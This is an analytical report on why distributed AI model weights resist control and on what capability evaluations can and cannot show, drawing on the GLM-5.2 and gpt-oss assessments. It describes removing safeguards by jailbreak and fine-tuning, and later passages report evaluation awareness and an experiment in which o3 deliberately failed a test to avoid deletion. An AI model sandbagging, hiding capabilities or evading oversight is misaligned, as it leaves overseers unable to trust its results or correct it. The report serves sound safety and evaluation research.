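# Capability Evaluations and Cybersecurity as Security Measures for Distributed AI Models

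## Why an AI model cannot be guarded like nuclear material

Governments and AI companies use capability evaluations and cybersecurity to try to limit the security risks of advanced AI models. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in a field that matters for security, such as hacking or biology. Cybersecurity here means protecting the model's files from theft and protecting other computer systems from attacks made with the model's help. Both measures matter so much because a finished AI model is a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, change it and pass it on, so states cannot guard it the way they guard plutonium or enriched uranium.

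### What the file contains

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer) through billions of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, a short program describing the network's layout, and enough hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's consent.

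An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights of a closed model stay private, and users reach it only through a service that the developer controls. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many developers who call a release open publish the weights but withhold the training data or part of the code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but this hardly matters for security, since the weights are what a person needs to repurpose it.

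People usually repurpose a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical letters so that it writes better ones. The same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train some of them into the weights, so that the model declines, for example, to write malicious software. They add others around the weights: filters that scan requests and answers, customer identity checks, and staff who watch for misuse and close accounts. These run on the developer's computers, so a person who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out.

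### How fast a model copies

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is among the largest open-weight models and so a hard case for the claim that copying is easy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, in a format that uses about 4 bits for each. The arithmetic is short:

- 2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes.
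- 11.2 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes on a 10-gigabit line.

The real file is larger, because the format also stores a scaling factor for each block of weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts it at 1.56 terabytes, which raises the transfer time to about 21 minutes. On a 1-gigabit office line, the transfer would take three and a half hours. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips, reports that four machines each downloaded a complete copy at the same time in about 32 minutes, or roughly 6.5 gigabits per second for each machine.

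Almost all of the cost of an AI model goes into producing the first copy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the largest training runs to soon cost billions of dollars if trends held.

### Four states of distribution

A model's weights may be only on the developer's servers, or the developer may have given copies to cloud companies or customers. A thief may have taken a copy, or the developer may have published the weights. The table shows which controls still work in each case.

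| Control | Developer's servers | Clouds or customers | Stolen | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | If the host runs them | No | Only if the user wants them |
| Monitoring and identity checks | Yes | If the host carries them out | No | No |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Yes | If the host complies | No | New downloads only |
| Legal hold over the user | Terms of use | Contract | Criminal law, if police find the thief | Licence, hard to enforce |

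A developer can undo a mistake in a model that runs only on its own servers. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that has over 3 million downloads a month and whose release OpenAI could not have reversed.

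A developer depends on other people to protect copies of its model held on clouds or by customers. Copies can also outnumber customers. When Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on four machines, each machine needed the entire file on its own disk, even though it computed only a quarter of the model. Kimi K3 is public, so those disks needed no protection, but a private model served the same way would leave four complete copies to guard for a single installation.

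Theft removes the developer's technical controls over the stolen copy, and the developer may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. A government or criminal group that steals a model for its own advantage has a reason not to share it, so, unlike with publication, the number of holders stays small for as long as that reason lasts.

Publishing a model's weights gives up the most control, and Casper and colleagues give several reasons why nobody can reverse publication or centrally manage its effects. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model. They can also alter the weights to remove trained-in safeguards or add harmful skills, and with enough data and effort, fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image generators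 have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Published models are also hard to monitor. No company sees the requests, so none can spot a pattern of misuse and block the user. Many people, often in several countries, modify and redistribute these models, and each of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers). Responsibility for any later harm then becomes hard to assign. Researchers also have trouble measuring how far a model has spread and what people do with it, which makes any comparison of its benefits and harms less reliable.

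The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Both remedies are partial, and licences do less. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited. The same lack of central control also has a benefit, because outside researchers can study an open-weight model directly without the developer's permission, as they did with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

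### The comparison with fissile material

Fissile material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, sustains the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. States control it through a system of treaties, inspections and export rules, and many proposals for AI borrow from that system. But the system depends on physical properties that a model's weights do not share.

The most basic difference is scarcity. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that control over plutonium and enriched uranium works because few suppliers have them and there is no other source, whereas people can copy knowledge and software indefinitely. Running a model also leaves its weights intact, unlike detonating a bomb, which uses up its material.

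Nuclear material is hard to produce in secret. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large, observable plants, while turning the material into a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Inspectors have therefore long concentrated on the production of material. Training an AI model in a large data centre is also conspicuous, but once the weights exist, copying them produces nothing that a satellite or an air sampler could detect.

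Accounting also fails for AI models, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original. Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with the material on hand, so missing plutonium shows up as a shortfall. A developer can account for all its own copies of a model and still not know that an intruder has another. Network logs may show an unusual transfer, if the intruder has not altered them.

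When an authority seizes diverted uranium, it knows that the previous holder no longer has it. Seizing a computer with a copied model on it doesn't provide that assurance, because other copies may exist.

This comparison simplifies the nuclear record. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation* attributes mainly to most governments weighing the benefits and drawbacks and deciding against the bomb. Similar restraint would help with AI, but companies have an incentive to make their models widely available because they earn money that way. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She counts finding that a nuclear policy would not transfer to AI as a useful lesson, and that lesson seems to hold for model weights.

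### The central argument

The case for evaluations and cyber protection as the main security measures runs as follows:

1. The danger lies in the weights. Whoever has them has the model's abilities and can remove its safeguards.
2. Weights copy cheaply.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. Policy must therefore learn how dangerous a model is before release, delay copying where it can, and harden the likely targets.

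Developers cannot recall copies of an AI model, and copying one is quick and cheap, so they have to test it while they still have the only copies. If they could recall copies, they could release a model, watch for harm and withdraw it, and testing before release would be prudent but not critical. If copying were slow and expensive, guarding a few sites might be enough. Secrecy can gain time, though perhaps only months, because open-weight models have tended to lag only slightly behind closed ones. That time is useful only if the organisations most likely to be attacked use it to repair their systems.

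### The objection from hardware

Anyone who copies a large model still needs equipment that few people own to run it. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips for Kimi K3 and sets a minimum of sixteen for the smaller B200. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service. The proper counterpart of plutonium may therefore be the chip. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a language model, like a nuclear explosion, requires finite physical inputs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes protecting the weights and also controlling chips in ways modelled on the controls for fissile material. Belfield adds that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between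 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

This is a good argument about training. Belfield estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. Running a finished model takes far less. The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s, an older chip that is not on vLLM's list of recommended hardware, for $64 an hour, or about $1,540 a day. These figures come from Hyperstack's promotion of its own service, and the price was for spare capacity that the company can take back at any time. Even at several times that price, a criminal group or a small firm could afford it. CoreWeave offers the model on as few as eight newer chips.

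The hardware requirement also falls after publication. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a third-party compressed version of the model, stores most of the weights at 2.5 bits each and runs on a single machine with eight H200 chips, though this kind of compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Most models are smaller to begin with. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models that Özcan and colleagues examined in 2025, the largest had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. AI Frontiers notes that the chips themselves are not secure either, citing large-scale smuggling of advanced NVIDIA chips into China.

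Hardware does limit how much an attacker can do with the model at once. Hyperstack's 32-chip installation could handle at most 49 requests at a time, according to its log. An attacker who wanted thousands of copies of the model working in parallel would need a much larger cluster, and a cloud company that checks its customers might refuse to supply one. The objection therefore qualifies the premise that the danger lies in the weights, since they are dangerous only with enough chips to run them. It does not affect the premises about copying and recall, and a person without chips can keep the file until chips become cheaper.

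### Two meanings of cyber protection

Cybersecurity serves two purposes in this argument. The first is to protect private model weights from theft, leaks and unauthorised changes. RAND, an American research institute, grades this protection in five security levels. The developer and any cloud company or customer that holds a copy of the weights are responsible for protecting them.

The other job is to secure the world against the model. This is ordinary defensive work, such as repairing software flaws, limiting what an intruder can reach and detecting break-ins early. It falls to hospitals, banks, software maintainers and everyone else whose systems an attacker might probe with a model's help.

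Publishing a model ends the first job because there is no longer a secret to keep. If a model is stolen, the first job ends for that copy, but the developer still has reason to keep other thieves out. The second job continues in both cases. After publication, it falls largely on organisations that had no say in the release and may have had no warning of what the model can do.

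## What a capability test can and cannot show

A hospital or software maintainer can prepare for a new model only if somebody has found out what it can do, usually through a capability evaluation. Testers give the model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and count how many it completes. Nobody can safely attack a real power grid or grow a real pathogen as a test, so testers use substitute tasks. Much of the dispute about evaluations concerns how well results on these tasks predict what the model can do in the real world.

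### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in some field, whether or not the model would normally agree to do it. Developers also run safeguard tests, which measure how easily a user can get harmful help from the model. Testers send it dangerous requests, often with a jailbreak (a wording that gets a model to drop its refusals), and count how many it answers. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives examples such as whether a model disables oversight to avoid a shutdown, conceals important information, or gives a false answer because the user would prefer it.

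A model may be able to write working attack software and still refuse every request to do so. A thief or a downloader can remove the refusals, so the result of a capability test matters more for a distributed model. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

### The main designs

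Question sets are the cheapest design. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of virology questions with reference answers, and a computer can mark the results. Question sets measure knowledge and reasoning but reveal little about whether a model can complete a long piece of work.

Agent tasks come closer to that. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Many cyber evaluations use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the tester hides a string of text inside a vulnerable program. An agent that produces the string must have broken in, which makes scoring simple. These tasks measure skill on a bounded problem that the tester knows can be solved.

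A real intrusion involves many such problems in a row, so some testers build a simulated network of several machines and measure how far an agent gets towards a goal such as a protected database. Every stage depends on the one before it, so these tests also measure planning and persistence. A simulated network usually lacks the staff who would notice and respond to a break-in at a real company.

Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a task, by comparing a group that uses the model with a group that uses existing tools, such as internet search. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) treat these trials as a separate method from benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting test results. They note that the trials often assign participants at random to isolate the model's effect. O'Brien considers the trials strong evidence of real-world risk. However,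 they take a long time and need human subjects, so developers have trouble fitting them in before a release.

### One assessment from start to finish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the American government. It assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17, when the weights had been publicly available for a month.

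For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers they controlled. They used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. To check that they had set the model up properly, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics. They did not use Z.ai's online service, and they warn that tests run through it could give different results.

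CAISI accessed the closed comparison models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, through cloud services, and for the capability tests it used versions with the service-level safeguards switched off. When a filter blocks a request, the model fails the task whether or not it was capable of completing it. GLM-5.2 had no such filters on CAISI's servers, so leaving them on for the closed models would have made those models look weaker than they are. It would also have hidden what someone who stole their weights could do with them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI follows the same reasoning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must give outside evaluators adequate access, for example to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

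The refusals trained into the weights stayed active in every model. CAISI did not test any copy from which someone had removed them.

Two of the tests measured hacking skill. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that takes advantage of the flaw. There are 16 levels of success, called flags, ranging from reaching the faulty code or crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captured. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and the score is the percentage solved.

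| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The standard error, a measure of chance variation, is about 1 point for ExploitBench and 3 for CTF-Archive, so chance does not explain the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models on either test. The gap on the science questions is small or absent because all four models score near the top of the scale. Anyone who had only the science scores would conclude that GLM-5.2 had caught up.

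PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so no developer can have trained a model on its tasks. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI measured it as significantly below that of the older Opus 4.6.

### The 400-point scale

CAISI also combines the results of many tests into one number for each model. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking human exams. The method gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and it finds the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds of success:

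probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that gains 400 points therefore improves as follows:

- On a task it solved 50% of the time, the odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, and it now succeeds about 91% of the time.
- On a task it solved 10% of the time, the odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, which is about 53%.
- On a task it solved 1% of the time, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, which is about 9%.

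The same gain in points can make an unreliable tool dependable on some tasks and barely matter on others. CAISI fitted separate scales for overall and cyber ability. It places GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) on the overall scale and with Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) on the cyber scale.

Rating models with a single number assumes that tasks run from easy to hard in the same order for every model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), a private security company's test of the same model, gives a reason for caution about that assumption. Irregular also ran the weights itself and placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. On bounded tasks, GLM-5.2 showed comparable technical depth and solved three that required several steps of exploitation. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage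 attack scenarios where GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both did better. It often got through reconnaissance or an early break-in before it stalled. Irregular concludes that GLM-5.2 falls short more in sustaining a long attack than in the sophistication of its techniques.

This is useful for defenders to know because a criminal with some experience could supply the missing persistence and use the model for the technical steps, whereas an amateur who hoped the model would run the entire attack would probably be disappointed. The general estimate is fairly solid, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also puts GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind the closed models.

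### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI tested safeguards separately. This time the closed models had their filters on, as they do for the public, while GLM-5.2 ran without added filters, as it would on a user's own machine.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused a cyber request depended heavily on how the testers put it. The model refused most of the 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI set, which involve building working exploits without any stated bad intent. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

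GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The cyber result agrees with CAISI's ExploitBench finding. The biology result goes further than CAISI's, which could be because the two groups chose different questions. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts.

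SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, the closed model in its comparison, because the model consistently refused. The refusals suggest that the safeguards work, but the test did not measure the capability that a thief would gain by stealing the model.

Refusals can distort a score in a way that is hard to see. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developer, covers three biology question sets that give credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, and the report does not list refusals separately for those sets, so a low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it declined to share it. For another biology test, the same developer removes this ambiguity by giving both the refusal rate and the accuracy with refusals excluded. McCaslin and colleagues want every developer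 to state which version of a model it tested, which safeguards were active and how the testers tried to elicit the model's best performance.

### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model breaks into a test system, it can break into systems of that kind, but testers learn less from a failed attempt. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish a minimum level of capability but never a maximum. There are two reasons for this, and more testing addresses only one.

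A model can fail a test by chance even if it is capable of passing, but more attempts reduce this uncertainty. Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. So ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds roughly one time in four. This is a one-sided bound; the two-sided interval that many scientists use would extend to 31%. The one-sided bound drops to about 3% after 100 straight failures and about 1% after 300.

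Even a low success rate can matter, because attackers can try many times. If the true rate is 5%, a tester who makes ten attempts will see only failures about 60% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that failed attempts require few resources and do not alert the victim.

The other reason is that these figures apply only to the prompt, tools and time limit that the testers used. Someone else may get more out of the same weights. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and there is no known way to tell when it is complete. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in one benchmark. A research project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt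 and all of them when it had several attempts.

Current models may need less help of this kind because developers now train them to work as agents, but it still affects their scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which does little more than prescribe a format for the answer. Further training can raise scores much more. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes how researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 on examples of security work, which raised its score on the hacking benchmark CyberGym from 29.6% to 58.1%. GLM-5.2, a larger model without that training, scored 43.3% under the same one-hour limit. A tester who had measured only the original Qwen would have underestimated its potential by about half.

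CAISI's budgets also limit what its tests can show. It allowed each model 300 messages per task on ExploitBench and 1 million tokens (fragments of words) on CTF-Archive, where text that the model only read counted for less. Limits like these make a comparison between models fair, but a criminal group could exceed them.

A score can also overstate ability. If the answers to a public benchmark were in a model's training data, the model may repeat them without having the skill. GLM-5.2's weaker results on the unpublished PortBench are a reason to treat its public coding scores with some caution. A successful test proves ability only when the tester can rule out memorisation, which is easier with new or private tasks.

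Testers can judge the risk of misuse without finding a model's true maximum capability, as long as they get more out of the model than attackers will. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. Testers of a closed model have advantages over attackers, such as versions without safeguards and the ability to train the model on dangerous tasks, but only while the weights stay private. Once a developer publishes the weights, attackers have the same access as the testers and can keep looking for years, using methods that did not exist at the time of the test. If they find a dangerous skill, the developer cannot recall the model.

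Some developers try to allow for this with a safety margin. They look for early signs of a dangerous skill and treat a model without them as safe for now. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this works reliably, because the skill might appear at the same time as its supposed early sign. Still, a margin is better than assuming a model is safe because it failed a test, and the larger the gap between a model's best result and a dangerous one, the less likely better elicitation is to close it.

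### Too little time

Good elicitation takes time, which testers often do not have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Often several of them share one connection with a usage cap, so they reach the cap before they can run a large evaluation. Computing costs are also rising because longer tasks use more computing power. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

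Harder tests are also expensive to build. When most leading models score around 95% on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said his company would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each to create the test responsibly, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

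Evaluators have more time to test a model once it is published, but their results can no longer influence the decision to publish it. CAISI needed no permission to test GLM-5.2, had no usage cap and could have continued for as long as its budget lasted, but Z.ai had already published the model.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers also assume that a model performs as well in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption has become less safe because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien cites UK AI Security Institute tests, published in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who look for remarks such as "this appears to be a test"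 will miss most cases.

Recognising a test is harmless if the model's performance stays the same, but a model may instead sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would face deletion. The model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing set. Nobody had told it to protect itself, but the researchers had planted an unusually direct reason to fail. The experiment therefore shows that sandbagging can happen but provides little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary tests.

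Tests of behaviour are easier for a model to game than capability tests. The model need only act well when it recognises a test, and testers have no answer key to compare with. Testers have some ways to check whether a model is sandbagging on a capability test. They can read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which is how much of the known sandbagging was found. They can also train the model on the task and see whether its score jumps suspiciously. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people have examples of the skill to train on, so it would not reveal a hacking technique that no human has discovered. Training a model or inspecting its inner workings also requires access that closed developers often withhold, though anyone can do both with an open-weight model.

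### From test scores to real harm

Even an accurate score measures performance only on the test's tasks, and real attacks can be harder or easier than those tasks. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and its patch, so the model does not have to find a flaw itself. But a real attacker can choose the easiest target available, combine the model with other tools and step in when it gets stuck.

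The gap is probably widest in biology, where the final steps take place in a laboratory and depend on manual skill. Models now outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether they also make beginners more capable in the laboratory. The trial had 153 novices, some working with the help of language models and the others with the internet alone. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer or covered only short tasks. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

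Of the novices with access to language models, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, so the models gave no measurable advantage on that outcome. If the two groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent roughly four people and five. With so few successes, a trial of this size would more often than not miss even a doubling of the success rate. Still, almost everyone in both groups failed, which is evidence against the idea that the models of the time could turn most beginners into competent virologists.

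The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for later ones. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 matches a closed model from December 2025, so people can already download a model that is newer, and probably stronger, than any the novices used.

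## Testing a model that its users can change

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it, but people who download a model can change it before they use it. A test of the published version can therefore greatly understate what they will be able to do with it. OpenAI's researchers saw this in 2025, when the company was deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. They gave the model long written questions about how people create biological threats, and it scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After they trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above their estimate of about 20% for human experts (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

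### What a worst-case evaluation measures

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to what it already knows, while training it in a dangerous field can add to that knowledge. Casper reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that people have deliberately removed the safeguards from 7,000 open models. Training a model in new skills takes more data and computing time than removing its refusals, but people may do it without bad intent. Wallace and colleagues point out that ordinary training in science or cybersecurity could also make a model better at causing harm.

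Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can pass on a modified model, so one person's modification can give many users a version with weakened safeguards. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Because everyone else may end up with the modified model, testers should ask what the most capable person willing to share one could produce.

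A worst-case evaluation tries to answer that question. The testers change the model as a capable attacker would and then run capability tests on the changed version. Leaving chance variation aside, the scores relate to each other as follows:

score of the published model ≤ best score among the versions tested ≤ best score an attacker could reach

An ordinary test gives only the figure on the left. A worst-case evaluation gives the middle figure, which is closer to the one on the right but can still fall short of it. The result also depends on which attacker the testers assume. Someone with a few hundred dollars can do much less to a large model than a company or government can, so a worst-case result means little unless the testers state the budget and skills they assumed.

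### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who has technical expertise, can collect data in a dangerous field and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing time, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers also used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few real attackers would have. They worked on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

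OpenAI's internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, track three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The study covered biology and cybersecurity. It left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level there and further training seemed unlikely to change that. The rules define a High level for each field. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

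The researchers wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with models already available, and how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores. They compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from the public version through jailbreaks, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

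#### Biology

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology tasks with access to a web browser. The table shows this version's results on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Task | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
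| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why a laboratory procedure failed | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures that they had carried out themselves and that were not available online, then introduced errors. Fine-tuned gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the other open-weight models on this test, whose answers the models could not have memorised. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, even though the researchers had created training material for that weakness.

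SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as high as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

Reports of the gap between gpt-oss and o3 differ slightly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points below OpenAI's leading closed model on tacit knowledge, whereas Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned version 1 point above o3. The two figures may describe different versions of gpt-oss. Either gap is small for a test of this kind, and the best open-weight and closed models all scored within five points of the estimate for human experts.

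#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on harder, professional-level ones. They also tested it on five simulated networks, four of which they rated easy. Training seemed to raise the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. On the simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints.

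The researchers explain why training helped so little. Gpt-oss had never refused their cyber tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The browser also helped little, because the model did not try it in 74% of cases and found helpful information with it in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses that had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Other ways of eliciting better performance added at most four percentage points.

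They also estimated how far an attacker could get through repetition. Their formula allows for the fact that a model tends to make the same mistakes again:

share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent, and a model with a 5% chance per attempt needs about 27 attempts to reach 75%. If α is 0.5, it needs about 730. The researchers estimated from gpt-oss's scores that it would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching published source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

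#### The decision to publish

Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was on average weaker than o3, so the researchers inferred that it was below High too. They also concluded that releasing it might add slightly to the biological capability that other open-weight models already offered.

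The inference is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored below o3, and neither model could complete a simulated attack without hints. In biology, the fine-tuned model matched o3 on SecureBio's tests and slightly exceeded it on one of OpenAI's own, so the conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. By then, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology.

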